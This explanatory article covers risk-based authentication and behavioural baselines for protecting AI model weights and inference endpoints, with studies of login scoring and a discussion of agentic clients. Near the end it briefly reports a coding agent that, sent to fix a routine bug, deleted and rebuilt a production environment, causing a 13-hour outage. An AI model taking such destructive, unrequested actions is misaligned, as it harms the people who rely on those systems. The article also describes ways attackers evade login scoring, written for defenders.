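# Risk-based authentication for AI model weights and inference endpoints, and where behavioural baselines fail for automated clients

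## Model weights, inference endpoints and the clients that use them

Risk-based authentication, or adaptive authentication, is a way of checking who is logging in to an online service. The service records the devices, networks and times of day of each account's past logins, which form the account's behavioural baseline. When somebody enters the right password, the service compares the new login with the baseline and computes a risk score, a number for how much more the login looks like an attack than like the account's owner. If the score is low, the owner notices nothing. If it passes a threshold, the service demands further proof, such as a code emailed to the owner, in what is called a step-up. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, describe the purpose as telling a legitimate login from an account takeover, in which someone who has stolen the credentials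 uses the account.

Engineers designed risk-based authentication for people, who have habits. AI developers need similar protection for two assets, the files that hold a model's weights and the network interface through which customers query the model. Much of the legitimate traffic to both comes from programs. A program has no phone to receive a code, and if an AI model is choosing the program's next step, the program's past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do.

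### Weights and where copies of them lie

A language model consists of an architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations, and a very large set of numbers used in them. Training sets these numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The policy research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights for protection because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: data, research, and computing time. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy is cheap by comparison. RAND put the computing cost at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 750 words of text. Apart from computing power, a thief needs only the architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights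 and might be inferred from them.

A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of a model, monitor what people do with it, refuse a user or switch it off. RAND counted one definite leak, and possibly a second, of a model that was close to the state of the art when it leaked. That count is based on news reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

Model weights can't just be locked away, because a model is only useful when it runs. During training, the weights sit in the memory of a cluster of AI chips, which writes a fresh copy to storage at intervals. Researchers load finished copies to study them or train them further, and the servers that answer customers also need the weights in memory. RAND's list of environments that need protection covers training, research, the developer's internal use, the public interface, and the premises of other organisations that run the model themselves.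 Most copies are in data centres, but according to *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published, some are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The machines that serve customers are a serious enough target that RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites to protect the models on them.

The size of a leading model's weights helps the defender somewhat. They run to terabytes, and RAND expects the need to move so much data to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. It also helps that few uses of the weights require unrestricted read access to the file. Most people and programs only need the model to perform tasks, which they can request through a narrow software interface.

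### What an inference endpoint gives a customer

Inference means running a trained model on new input, and an inference endpoint is the network interface through which a client requests it. A customer's program sends text over the internet, along with a secret string tied to the customer's account. The provider's servers check the string, look up what the account may use and how much it may spend, and pass the text to machines that hold the weights. Those machines compute and return a reply. Some endpoints offer more than text, such as token probabilities or further training on the customer's data, but the weights always stay with the provider.

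A thief needs to copy model weights only once, and nothing the developer then does to the compromised account can undo the theft. Misuse of an endpoint lasts only as long as the attacker has access, and each request may look like any other customer's. In a distillation campaign, for example, an attacker covertly queries a model on a large scale to train another model on its outputs. Because this takes many requests, the endpoint's provider has some time to notice, while a developer protecting a weights file may not.

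### Authentication, authorisation and anomaly detection

Suppose an engineer at an AI company requests a copy of the weights from a storage server. Google Cloud's documentation defines authentication as determining the identity of the principal seeking access. A principal is the person, organisation or program on whose authority a request is made, in this case the engineer. Authorisation determines whether the principal may have this kind of access to this file. Anomaly detection checks whether the request resembles earlier ones. Even if the engineer's password is correct and their role includes permission to read the file, the request may still be unusual, because they have never copied the whole file before and it is three in the morning.

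Unusual requests are often innocent, since people buy new laptops, travel and work late before deadlines. Authentication and authorisation produce a yes or a no, but how unusual a request is varies by degree, so somebody has to set a threshold. Risk-based authentication uses anomaly detection to decide how much authentication to require. In its basic form it doesn't change authorisation, so once the engineer passes the step-up check, the account can do everything it could do before.

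### What a credential proves

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as a process in which a claimant proves possession and control of something tied to an account, and the service concludes that the claimant is the account's owner. That conclusion is the weak point, and its safety depends on how hard it is for anyone else to obtain the same thing.

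People reuse passwords, and attackers automatically try leaked ones on other websites, so services also check other evidence, such as a phone, a hardware key, a fingerprint, or the habits used to calculate a risk score. To spare the user from typing a password for every request, the service then issues a session token, a temporary secret that the browser presents with each later request. Google Cloud compares tokens to hotel keys. A guest shows documents once at the desk and receives a key that opens only their own room and the guest lift. NIST's *Session Management* requires session secrets to expire and services to repeat the authentication periodically to confirm that the person is still there. A related token, the access token, lets an application act for a user and can remain valid long after the user has left. NIST therefore forbids services from treating an access token alone as a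 sign that the user is present.

An API (application programming interface) key is a secret string that a program sends with every request to an interface such as the inference endpoint. The key is the credential, and normally whoever holds it can use it. *RFC 6750*, an internet standard, defines a bearer token by the same property, that any party in possession of it can use it in any way that any other holder can. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about identity for AI agents, concludes that static API keys and bearer tokens "do not prove identity".

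Passwords and API keys both work for anyone who has them, but a key is weaker evidence than a login because less information comes with it. A person who logs in uses a device at a particular place and time, and can answer a further question if the service has doubts. A request with an API key may carry little besides the key and a network address, and the address may belong to a cloud server that the customer rented that morning. NIST also describes keys lying unprotected in configuration files and logs, and a busy development team may paste one key into several programs. An ordinary Google Cloud key identifies only a project, for billing and quotas, and not who made the call.

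A service account, which represents a program instead of a person and has its own name and permissions, narrows this gap. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) introduced service accounts for the Claude API. A customer's programs no longer have to share one key, because each can have a separate identity with its own permissions and activity log, although API keys still work. A service account makes the provider's records clearer but does not by itself strengthen the proof of identity. If the program authenticates with a stored private key, having that key is similar to knowing a user's password, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys*.

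### Scripted clients and agentic clients

A scripted client follows fixed instructions. For example, a shop might run a nightly 2 a.m. job that collects the day's customer emails, sends each one to a model with the same request for a one-line summary, and files the results. The number of emails varies, but the machine, the hour and the wording of the request stay the same. The job is still a scripted client even though it uses an AI model, because the script determines each step.

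In an agentic client, an AI model chooses the next action. A coding assistant asked to find out why a payment page fails might read some files, run a test, search the documentation, change a line and run the test again, sending requests to an inference endpoint between these steps. The next day's task may need five requests or five hundred, in a different order and with different contents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the code-based automation that organisations have used for well over a decade. By its definition, agents can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals, and an agent may fetch tools and data for its model several times during one task. NIST adds that agents can unpredictably try several routes to a goal, and may use tools or data that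 nobody expected.

Providers can find it hard to tell the two sorts of client apart. One API key may serve a nightly job and a dozen agents at once. NIST also reports that people now commonly hand their own credentials to agents. The agent's activity is then logged as the person's, and presumably becomes part of that person's baseline. This can happen inside an AI company as well as among its customers. Booth and colleagues list software development, deployment and security analysis among the likely uses of agents in organisations, and at an AI developer some of that work is done close to the weights.

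NIST's digital identity guidelines, which US federal agencies follow, use "person" to mean a natural person and do not explicitly address authentication between machines or API access on someone's behalf. In the NIST glossary, "login" also refers to a session between a person and a system. In spring 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public what would count as strong authentication for an AI agent.

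### Four threats

A method that scores deviations from past behaviour needs a legitimate user's history for comparison. The main threats to weights and endpoints differ sharply in whether such a history exists.

| Threat | Main target | Is there a legitimate past from which the attacker departs? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with stolen employee credentials | Weights | Yes. The employee has a record of logins and work, and the intruder is someone else. |
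| An authorised insider | Weights | In part. The record is the insider's own, so only a change in conduct can stand out. |
| A thief using a customer's API key | Endpoint | Yes, but it is the past of the customer's software, which may be irregular. |
| An attacker who opens accounts under false identities | Endpoint | No. Everything the account has ever done is the attacker's doing. |

Stolen employee credentials are the closest match to the account takeovers that Wiefling and colleagues studied. RAND lists several ways to obtain them, including deceiving staff, cracking passwords and finding exposed credentials. An intruder can imitate the employee's usual circumstances only after learning what they are.

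Authentication accepts an insider because the insider is a legitimate user. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND's list of routes to insider access includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. The last fits the table slightly less well, because an employee who joined in order to steal has an ordinary-looking record that was the attacker's from the first day, much like a false account.

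Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who obtained a victim's AI API keys from the victim's software vendors. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The account had a history of legitimate use, but how clearly the intruders' activity differed from it would depend on how regular the owner's traffic had been. Three weeks of hacking should be obvious if the key normally ran a nightly summary job, but might be much harder to notice if it served a fleet of coding agents.

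Anthropic also describes relays, services that forward other people's requests to a model through accounts they control. Their operators open thousands of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. One relay account, created with a randomly generated email address shortly before use, carried tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Scoring such an account against its own history does not work, because the first day's misuse becomes the baseline for the second. The provider has to compare it with other accounts, or examine how its operator signed up and paid. Relays also use stolen API keys, so one buyer's requests may reach the provider partly through an account with a genuine history and partly through accounts with none.

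## How a login is scored

When a browser submits a username and password, the request also carries an IP address, the number the network uses to deliver the reply. The server can use this address to look up the network operator, such as a home internet provider or a university, and usually the country and region. The browser also sends a user agent string, a line of text that names the browser, its version and the operating system. The server's clock gives the hour and the weekday. With a little extra code, the server can also measure the round-trip time, which is how long a small message takes to reach the user's device and come back.

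Researchers call these facts features, and the features of an account's past successful logins make up its baseline. Each new login that raises no alarm is added to the baseline. So is one that passes a step-up, at least in the open-source version that *Risk-Based Authentication for OpenStack* (Unsel, Wiefling and colleagues, 2023) presents for a cloud computing platform. This makes a new laptop familiar over time, but it also makes an intruder who gets through once look less unusual the second time.

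### Counting familiar features

The simplest score is the fraction of the login's checked features that occur anywhere in the account's history. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, took it from OpenAM, a free program for managing sign-ons. If the software checks the IP address, country and browser, a user who opens their usual laptop in a café near home has a familiar country and browser but a new address, so the score is two out of three, or 0.67. The score rises with familiarity, so here a low value triggers the step-up.

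A count of matching features gives an address the user has used once, two years ago, as much credit as the one they use every morning. It also gives a browser that half of all customers use as much credit as one that almost nobody else has. Three features allow only four possible scores, which leaves an administrator little room to adjust the threshold. On the e-learning website that Wiefling and colleagues studied, the simple model blocked 98% of simulated targeted attacks at one threshold, but only 75% after a tiny change.

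### The likelihood ratio

*Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) scores a login with probabilities instead of a count. The score compares how probable the login would be if it came from an attacker with how probable it would be if it came from the account's owner.

Call the account u, the features of the login x, an attack A and a legitimate login L, and read the upright bar as "given". Everyone under discussion has entered the right password, since the service turns the others away regardless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the odds that this login is an attack:

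p(A | x, u) / p(L | x, u) = [p(x, u | A) / p(x, u | L)] × [p(A) / p(L)]

The last bracket is how common attacks are relative to legitimate logins. It is the same for every login, so it doesn't affect how logins rank against each other, and the service can fold it into the threshold. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if a service knew these probabilities exactly, setting a threshold on this ratio would give the highest possible detection rate (the share of attacks that the service flags) for a given false-alarm rate (the share of legitimate logins that it flags). Real services have to estimate the probabilities, often from a handful of logins per person, and the remaining steps make that possible.

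The ratio first splits into a part about the features and a part about the account:

p(x, u | A) / p(x, u | L) = [p(x | u, A) / p(x | u, L)] × [p(u | A) / p(u | L)]

Few people log in often enough for a service to count how frequently they combine a particular address with a particular browser. Freeman and colleagues therefore treat the features as independent of each other, which lets them estimate each one separately and multiply the results. They also assume that attackers do not adapt their features to the victim, so that p(x | u, A) becomes p(x | A). A second use of Bayes' rule rewrites this in terms of two quantities. One is how often a feature value occurs in everybody's logins, which is easy to count. The other is its reputation, meaning how likely a login with that value is to be an attack. A service with no data on attacks can treat all values as equally suspicious, and then the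 reputation term disappears into the threshold as well. What remains is the form that later studies mostly use:

risk score = [p(x₁) / p(x₁ | u, L)] × [p(x₂) / p(x₂ | u, L)] × … × [p(u | A) / p(u | L)]

Each feature contributes the share of all logins that have its value, divided by the share of this user's logins that have it. In the last bracket, p(u | L) is the account's share of all legitimate logins. If the service's operators don't know which accounts attackers prefer, they set p(u | A) to one divided by the number of accounts. Someone who logs in ten times as often as the average user then gets a tenth of the average user's score for the same features.

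The assumptions are all false to some degree. Mobile browsers are more common on phone carriers' networks, so a user who switches to a new phone with a new carrier changes two features at once, and the formula multiplies their effects as if they were independent. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge the dependence but found that address and browser still complemented each other. The assumption about attackers is reasonable for a criminal working through a list of a million leaked passwords but wrong for one who has studied the victim. Leaving out the reputation term assumes that attackers use the same mix of networks and browsers as customers.

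### A worked example

For a user who logs in about as often as the average, the last bracket equals one. Suppose this user's home network accounts for 90% of their own logins and 1% of everyone's, and their browser for 80% and 10%. They then log in with a network and a browser they have never used before, but which are just as common among the other customers. The service can't use a share of zero for these, so it assigns 0.1% to the network and 1% to the browser.

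| Feature of the login | Share of everyone's logins | Share of this user's logins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual network | 1% | 90% | 0.011 |
| Usual browser | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |
| New network | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| New browser | 10% | 1% | 10 |

The usual network with the usual browser scores 0.011 × 0.125, or about 0.0014. A new network with a new browser scores 100, which is 72,000 times as high. A new laptop on the usual network scores 0.11, while the old laptop on a new network scores 1.25, because the usual network is rarer among other people than the usual browser and is therefore stronger evidence of who is logging in. With a threshold of 1, the service would challenge the login from the new network but not the one from the new laptop.

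A feature doesn't affect the score if it is as common among all customers as it is for the user. For example, if a user logs in with a certain browser 80% of the time and 80% of all customers use it too, its ratio is one. The ratio is also useful only when a user keeps returning to a few values, which a program running on rented cloud servers may not do.

### Values the user has never shown

The 0.1% and 1% in the example are probabilities assigned to events that have not happened yet. Without them, the service would divide by zero at the first login from a new address. To avoid this, the service takes a little probability from the values it has recorded and reserves it for those it has not. This technique, called smoothing, comes from language modelling, where the same problem arises with words missing from the training data.

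Freeman and colleagues give an example with nine logins from nine different addresses. If the service assumes that three more addresses will appear, each of the twelve gets a probability of 1/12. That is too high for a login from the other side of the world, which would count as no more unusual than one from the next street. They therefore group addresses by network operator and operators by country. When a user logs in from an unknown address, the service can check how familiar the operator is, or failing that, the country. It can use the most specific level for which it has data or a weighted average of all levels. The same method works for browsers, since a new version of a familiar browser on a familiar operating system is only slightly unusual.

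Detection depended heavily on how much probability the model reserved for unseen addresses. The first version allowed for one unseen address per operator, which made a login from an entirely new country half as probable as one from a known address. The researchers thought the gap should be far larger, so they assumed that each group had as many unseen addresses as the service had already seen there, which left less probability for each. With the rest of the model unchanged, detection at a 10% false-alarm rate rose from 43% to 88%. An engineer who copies the formula without this change could build a system that misses most attacks.

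### Which features are worth having

A useful feature stays stable for one person, differs between people, and is hard for an attacker to copy. Freeman and colleagues split the last property into how easily an attacker can learn a feature and how easily they can mimic it. A feature is phishable if an attacker who watches one login, for example through a fake login page, learns what they would have to reproduce. A phishable feature may still be hard to mimic. The IP address is phishable, but using it, or even another address at the same operator, requires access to a machine on that network. The user agent string is phishable and easy to fake, because the attacker's software can send the same line of text. The time between logins is hard to learn from a single login, but at LinkedIn it looked much the same for attackers and owners, so it was of little use.

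In the broadest comparison, Wiefling and colleagues recorded 247 features from 780 medical students on an e-learning site over nearly two years. Because most of the students lived in one city, they shared many networks, which made them harder to tell apart. The researchers had no real attacks to study, so they simulated attackers using the features of other students. They kept a feature if it varied enough to be hard to guess and widened the gap between the attackers' scores and the account owners' scores.

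Only the IP address was good enough to use alone. Seven more features qualified as strong additions to it: the network operator, the region, the hour, the weekday combined with the hour, and the round-trip time at three levels of rounding. The server measures or derives all of these itself, so an attacker can't change them by editing what the browser sends. Another 27 features qualified as weaker additions, among them the user agent string, the screen size and the language setting. These mostly come from the browser, which the attacker controls, but the user agent string improved the results considerably when the researchers split it into browser, operating system and type of device. A cookie that the site had stored in the browser earlier separated owners from attackers best, but the researchers advise against scoring it because the models can't cancel an old cookie. A thief who stole one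 along with the password could look like the owner indefinitely.

Round-trip time, the least familiar of the server-side features, is how long a message takes to travel from the server to the user's device and back. An attacker in another country can rent an IP address in the victim's city through a VPN, which relays traffic through another location. But the server's message still has to reach the attacker's real device and return, which takes longer. To fake a short round-trip time, the attacker needs a device in the right area. The students' browsers answered five such messages at each login, and the server kept the shortest time to reduce noise.

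In *Pump Up Password Security!*, Wiefling and colleagues tested the same feature, round-trip time, on mobile users of a Norwegian telecommunications company. They used it in place of the full IP address and kept only the operator and country. The average score of simulated targeted attackers was 68 times the average legitimate score, compared with 70 times with the full address. A service could therefore delete full addresses, which are sensitive personal data, with little loss of security.

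### Where to put the thresholds

Freeman and colleagues use two thresholds. The service lets the user in if the score is below the lower one, asks for more proof if it is between the two, and refuses the login if it is above the upper one. Unsel and colleagues note that refusal seems to be rare in practice, presumably because a wrongly refused account owner has no way to correct the mistake.

A raw score means little to an administrator. For a sample of real scores, Unsel and colleagues suggest that a score above 0.003 might count as medium risk and one above 0.018 as high. They suspect that developers would expect thresholds closer to 0.5 and 1. Adding a feature also shifts the scale, because each feature multiplies the score by another factor. In practice, an administrator replays old logins and chooses the threshold that gives a tolerable false-alarm rate or a desired detection rate.

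Wiefling and colleagues noticed that scores fall as an account's history grows, for owners and attackers alike, so a single threshold for all accounts is not ideal. They fitted a curve to the scores of 100,000 legitimate logins and used it as a threshold that starts high and falls with each login. At the same detection rates, users faced fewer step-ups than under a fixed threshold, but security was less predictable. When the researchers repeated the fitting on 24 different stretches of data, the share of real account takeovers that scored above the threshold ranged from 66% to 87%.

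A bank might prefer the rule in *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026), which accepts, challenges or rejects a login depending on which option has the lowest expected cost, including fraud losses and the nuisance to users. For example, if a takeover costs $2,000, the annoyance of a challenge is valued at 20 cents, and the challenge always stops the thief, it is worth challenging any login with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. To use this rule, a service has to turn its risk scores into true probabilities, which requires knowing how common attacks are. Attacks are so rare that most high scores belong to innocent users. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) suggests a more cautious start, in which analysts first use the scores as one signal among others and the organisation only later lets them affect who gets in.

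### What the LinkedIn data showed

Freeman and colleagues built their baselines from six months of successful LinkedIn logins in 2014. They scored about 300,000 legitimate logins from the following six months, along with two sets of real attacks. One came from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that had obtained users' passwords. The other consisted of accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. For comparison, they tried a simple rule that flags any login from a country new to the account.

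| Rule | Legitimate logins flagged | Botnet logins flagged | Compromised accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New country | 3.7% | 99% | 6.7% |
| Likelihood ratio, weighted | 10% | 95% | 77% |

The country rule was almost perfect against the botnet but nearly useless against the compromised accounts, because LinkedIn already checked countries at the time and the takeovers that went through were mostly those that passed this check. For the same reason, the 77% probably understates how well the ratio would do against all attempted takeovers. The authors describe the gain on compromised accounts as a factor of 12, but the ratio also flagged nearly three times as many legitimate logins as the country rule did.

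The model in the table uses only the address and the browser. At a 10% false-alarm rate, each detected less than half of the attacks alone, and together they detected 75%. Using the confirmed attacks to learn how much weight to give each term raised detection to 89%. For a new service with no confirmed attacks to learn from, detection should be closer to 75%. The length of an account's login history made little difference. The model caught 75% of the compromised accounts with fewer than eight past logins and 77% of those with more.

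The researchers also simulated four attackers who all knew the password. The first ran a script on rented servers, the second used a botnet with random browsers, and the third chose addresses in the victim's country. The model caught at least 99% of the login attempts by each of these three. The fourth also copied the victim's user agent string and got past the model about a quarter of the time.

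That last result depends heavily on LinkedIn's private reputation scores for addresses and browsers. Without these scores, detection of the fourth attacker fell from 74% to 19%. This drop somewhat overstates their value, because the simulation picked the attackers' addresses in proportion to the same scores. For the real compromised accounts, detection fell less, from 77% to 60%, and for the real botnet it rose slightly.

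### A small website and a large one

The LinkedIn study reports detection rates but not how often an individual user would have to prove their identity. Wiefling and colleagues measured this for the e-learning site by replaying all 9,555 logins in order and scoring each one against the login history up to that point. They set the threshold to block a chosen share of simulated attackers. The naive attacker logs in from anywhere in the world with a popular browser. The VPN attacker uses an IP address in the victim's country, and the targeted attacker also knows the victim's area and typical devices.

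At a threshold that blocked 99.5% of targeted attackers, the median student faced two step-ups in 12 logins. This fell to one step-up at 99% and none below 98%. The researchers considered a login history long enough once the median user faced a step-up at fewer than half of their logins. By that measure, blocking 99.5% of attackers required one past login, and blocking 99.9% required ten.

*Pump Up Password Security!* repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. The Norwegian company Telenor supplied a year of data from the sign-on service for its cloud storage and billing pages. The data covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts, of which 12.5 million succeeded. The median user logged in twice. The researchers gave their simulated attackers addresses from failed logins that matched a public list of attack addresses. The table gives the number of logins per step-up for a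 legitimate user with 12 logins on record.

| Share of simulated attackers blocked | Naive | VPN | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | no step-up | 12 | 12 |

In both studies, users faced fewer step-ups as the history grew, and Wiefling and colleagues conclude that the method behaves much the same on a large service as on a small one. But at the 99% level, Telenor's customers faced three times as many step-ups as the students did, a gap that a company would surely notice. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers constructed the attackers, which differed between the two studies.

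With 99% of VPN and targeted attackers blocked, people who logged in daily faced a step-up about every fourth time, while those who logged in weekly or less faced one almost every time. The paper attributes this to browsers updating and addresses changing between rare visits. The last bracket of the formula also raises the score of anyone who seldom logs in. To challenge monthly visitors as rarely as daily ones, the service would have had to block only 97% of targeted attackers instead of 99.5%. Eight stored logins per user were enough for a stable setup at 99.5%, and the paper recommends keeping between 6 and 12 months of data.

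The Telenor data also contained 87 real takeovers that the company's security team had found. The researchers replayed these as a fourth and most capable kind of attacker, which was much harder to catch than the other three. With a threshold that flagged 68 of the 87 takeovers, legitimate users with 12 logins on record had to give a second proof twice. With one that flagged 72, they had to do so seven times. To flag 78, the service would have had to ask these users for a second proof at every login, and it could ask everyone for that without scoring logins at all.

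The results above 99% come from simulated attackers, and detection rates were lower for real takeovers. LinkedIn's model caught 77% of them while challenging one in ten legitimate logins, and the Telenor model caught 78% while challenging about one in six. Neither set of takeovers is representative, because LinkedIn's had already got past another filter and Telenor's were only those that somebody noticed. Still, a detection rate of a little under 80% seems a better guide than 99% for an intruder who makes some effort. Most attackers don't make that effort. Of the attacks that the researchers identified at Telenor, 97% came from outside the victim's country, as did 99% of the LinkedIn botnet's logins.

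The two studies disagree about whether reputation data helps. At Telenor, where the researchers estimated the reputation of addresses and browsers from failed logins, adding it made the results worse against every kind of attacker. Attackers had often picked popular browsers, so the many customers with the same browsers also looked suspicious. Reputation data helped at LinkedIn, possibly because its scores were based on all kinds of abuse across the site. A service that has only crude reputation data, such as estimates from failed logins, is probably better off leaving it out.

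Scoring can also be slow. A straightforward implementation counts through the entire login history for each score, which took 5.6 seconds with all of Telenor's successful logins. An attacker could overload such a service by logging in repeatedly. The researchers cut the time to 0.2 seconds by keeping running totals for each feature value.

### What online services do in practice

Companies rarely publish their scoring rules, so outsiders have to infer them. In *Is This Really You?*, Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2019) opened 224 accounts for 28 invented people at eight large services. For weeks, software logged in to these accounts from Cologne and imitated a human user, including uneven typing and scrolling. The researchers then changed one or more features at a time and observed how the services responded.

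The games shop GOG.com asked for a code whenever the IP address was new, even if it belonged to the same building. Google, Amazon and LinkedIn accepted an address in Frankfurt but asked for more proof when the login came from Paris. LinkedIn also asked for more proof with the Frankfurt address when any one other feature was new, such as the browser or the language, whereas Google did so only when both the browser and the time had changed. Amazon reacted only to the address. Facebook asked for more proof on only two of the accounts, both unusually active, and Steam, Twitch and iCloud never did. The researchers concluded that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn used a score over several features, with Amazon and LinkedIn using a simpler form. Black-box tests like these can't reveal the formula, and a service that didn't ask for more proof may have alerted its own staff.

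Makowski and Pöhn retested three of the services in late 2022 and could confirm only part of this (*Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, 2023). Google's reaction now depended on how the account had been created. Logging in over public Wi-Fi triggered a check for accounts opened on a desktop computer, where Google required a phone number, but not for accounts opened on an Android phone, even if the owner had added a number later. Amazon asked users to retype the password and solve a CAPTCHA, which would hardly deter a human thief who has the password. Facebook either let users in or blocked them with a false message about incorrect credentials. The study used only 14 accounts, and Facebook may have blocked some because it recognised them as fakes, but the results suggest that large services use factors that appear in neither published model.

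Some services also assess the risk of password-reset requests, which an attacker can use to avoid a check at login. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) found that Google, LinkedIn and Amazon do this. But Unsel and colleagues cite a survey of 235 popular services in which 78% used no form of risk-based authentication.

### Newer measurements

Nobody seems to have repeated the LinkedIn or Telenor measurements on a new set of real takeovers in 2025 or 2026. The researchers had to delete the original Telenor data for privacy reasons, but they published an artificial data set with the same statistical properties, which others can use to test new models.

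Recent work tends to change the model instead. Sasikumar and Nagarajan (2026) trained a machine-learning system and report 97.8% accuracy. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it misjudges about 3% of attacks and 3% of legitimate logins. They also report 99.4% precision (the share of flagged cases that belong to the target class) and 98.0% recall (the share of the target class that the system flags). If accuracy, precision and recall describe the same test in the usual way, about 88% of the test records must have belonged to the target class. Either that class was legitimate logins, or the test contained a far larger share of attacks than any real service sees.

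Sasikumar and Nagarajan report that, on a larger set of two million records, their system allowed 349,923 logins instead of 349,432 and denied 1,228 instead of 1,462. This is an improvement only if the additional logins it allowed came from the accounts' owners.

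## What a behavioural baseline assumes about the client

Nothing in the risk formula requires the account to belong to a person, and companies also apply the idea to machines. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) is the security industry's name for software that keeps a behavioural baseline for each person and for each "entity", such as a laptop, a server or a service account. It raises an alert when one of them does something that its record makes unlikely. Treating such an alert as a sign of theft takes five premises:

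1. One credential stands for one actor.
2. The actor's behaviour is steady enough for the past to predict the future.
3. The behaviour differs from other clients' behaviour.
4. The service has enough history, and none of it comes from an attacker.
5. An attacker who has the credential can't also reproduce the behaviour.

If all five assumptions hold, a thief should look unusual. The service raises false alarms when the owner behaves erratically, and it misses thefts when the thief behaves like the owner.

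How well the premises hold varies greatly between clients. The first two examples are an employee who logs in from a laptop and the shop's nightly job that summarises customer emails. The third is a company gateway, a program that forwards the requests of thousands of staff to a model through one API key. The fourth is a coding agent that a developer uses all day. The fifth is a short-lived team of agents, in which a lead agent starts forty copies of itself to search a large code base and shuts them down twenty minutes later.

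### Who is behind a credential

Employees' behaviour is harder to baseline than it seems because AI agents often work under their logins. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding tools.

People's accounts mixed human and automated activity before AI agents existed. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States has published 58 days of login records from its internal network. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found that user accounts in these records were about two-thirds as active at weekends as on weekdays, and that on most days an active account touched six or more machines. In a synthetic data set of office workers, weekend activity was about 5% of the weekday level. Canale attributes the difference to automation running under people's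 accounts.

The premise fails completely for the company gateway, although its total traffic may be very steady. Suppose 5,000 staff each send 40 requests a day on average, with a standard deviation of 40. If they act independently, the total averages 200,000 requests a day with a standard deviation of about 2,800, or 1.4%. A thief who adds 2,000 requests a day would stay within the ordinary variation. But staff share deadlines and holidays, so the total varies more, and a thief could add even more requests without standing out.

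The service has to choose what to keep a record of for the team of agents. A record for the key mixes all the copies and their tasks, while a record for each copy ends after twenty minutes.

### Scripts can be more regular than people

The nightly job fits the baseline's assumptions better than any employee does, because its location, device and hours don't normally change. If it has sent every request for a year from one server to one model, a request from a second server or to a service it has never called is a strong sign that something has changed. An engineer can usually find out quickly whether the change is innocent, because somebody must have edited or moved the script.

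Canale tested baselines for people and machines side by side in a simulated company, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The simulation had 200 people, 23 software services and about 415,000 logged events a day. Canale inserted 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembled them. The baselines learned for 12 hours, then flagged anything new for a given person or service and any volume far from the average. They detected every case in which an attack made a service call a function it had never called before.

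Across all attacks, however, the baselines did worse on machines than on people. The table gives averages over ten simulated 36-hour worlds, in which the baselines raised 317 false alerts a day.

| Kind of attack | Share that the baselines detected |
|---|---|
| Misuse of people's accounts | 57% |
| Misuse of services, jobs and machines | 38% |
| Malicious behaviour by running code | 67% |
| All attacks | 56% |

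The 38% detection rate for machines reflects which baselines Canale had built more than how regular machines are. Three of the eight machine attack types consisted only of unusually large transfers. The system missed them all because it kept no volume baseline for the logs that recorded them. Without those three types, the detection rate for machines would be roughly 60%, about the same as for people.

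Canale later added the missing baselines to a larger detection system. One version compared each volume with the same service's volume at the same hour of the day, and the other ignored the hour. The hourly version found 29 of 39 large transfers and raised no false alerts. The version that ignored the hour found 24, and all ten of its false alerts came from nightly backups, which raised traffic between sites to about 30 times its daytime level. It also missed 12 of the 14 attacks that copied data between sites, because the backups had made large transfers look ordinary. A script's regular schedule therefore helps detection only if the baseline takes the schedule into account.

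These results are close to a best case. Every system in the simulation kept complete logs, and Canale wrote the hourly baselines after seeing which attacks had escaped. The 317 false alerts a day are also far more than a small team could investigate. With a limit of ten a day, the original baselines found only 7% of attacks.

Regular behaviour also does not show that a client is harmless. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) points out that many automated programs are designed to run quietly and steadily for long periods, and that a detector may learn to treat this as normal even if no human could behave that way. By contrast, *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* treats very regular intervals between logins as characteristic of automated attempts. A score designed for people could therefore penalise a nightly job for running on schedule, so the service needs to identify what kind of client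 it is scoring.

### Why an agent's past predicts less

A coding agent's requests vary with its task and with its own choices. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. A baseline might well have flagged this, and an alert would have been useful, but it would not have meant that someone had stolen the agent's credential.

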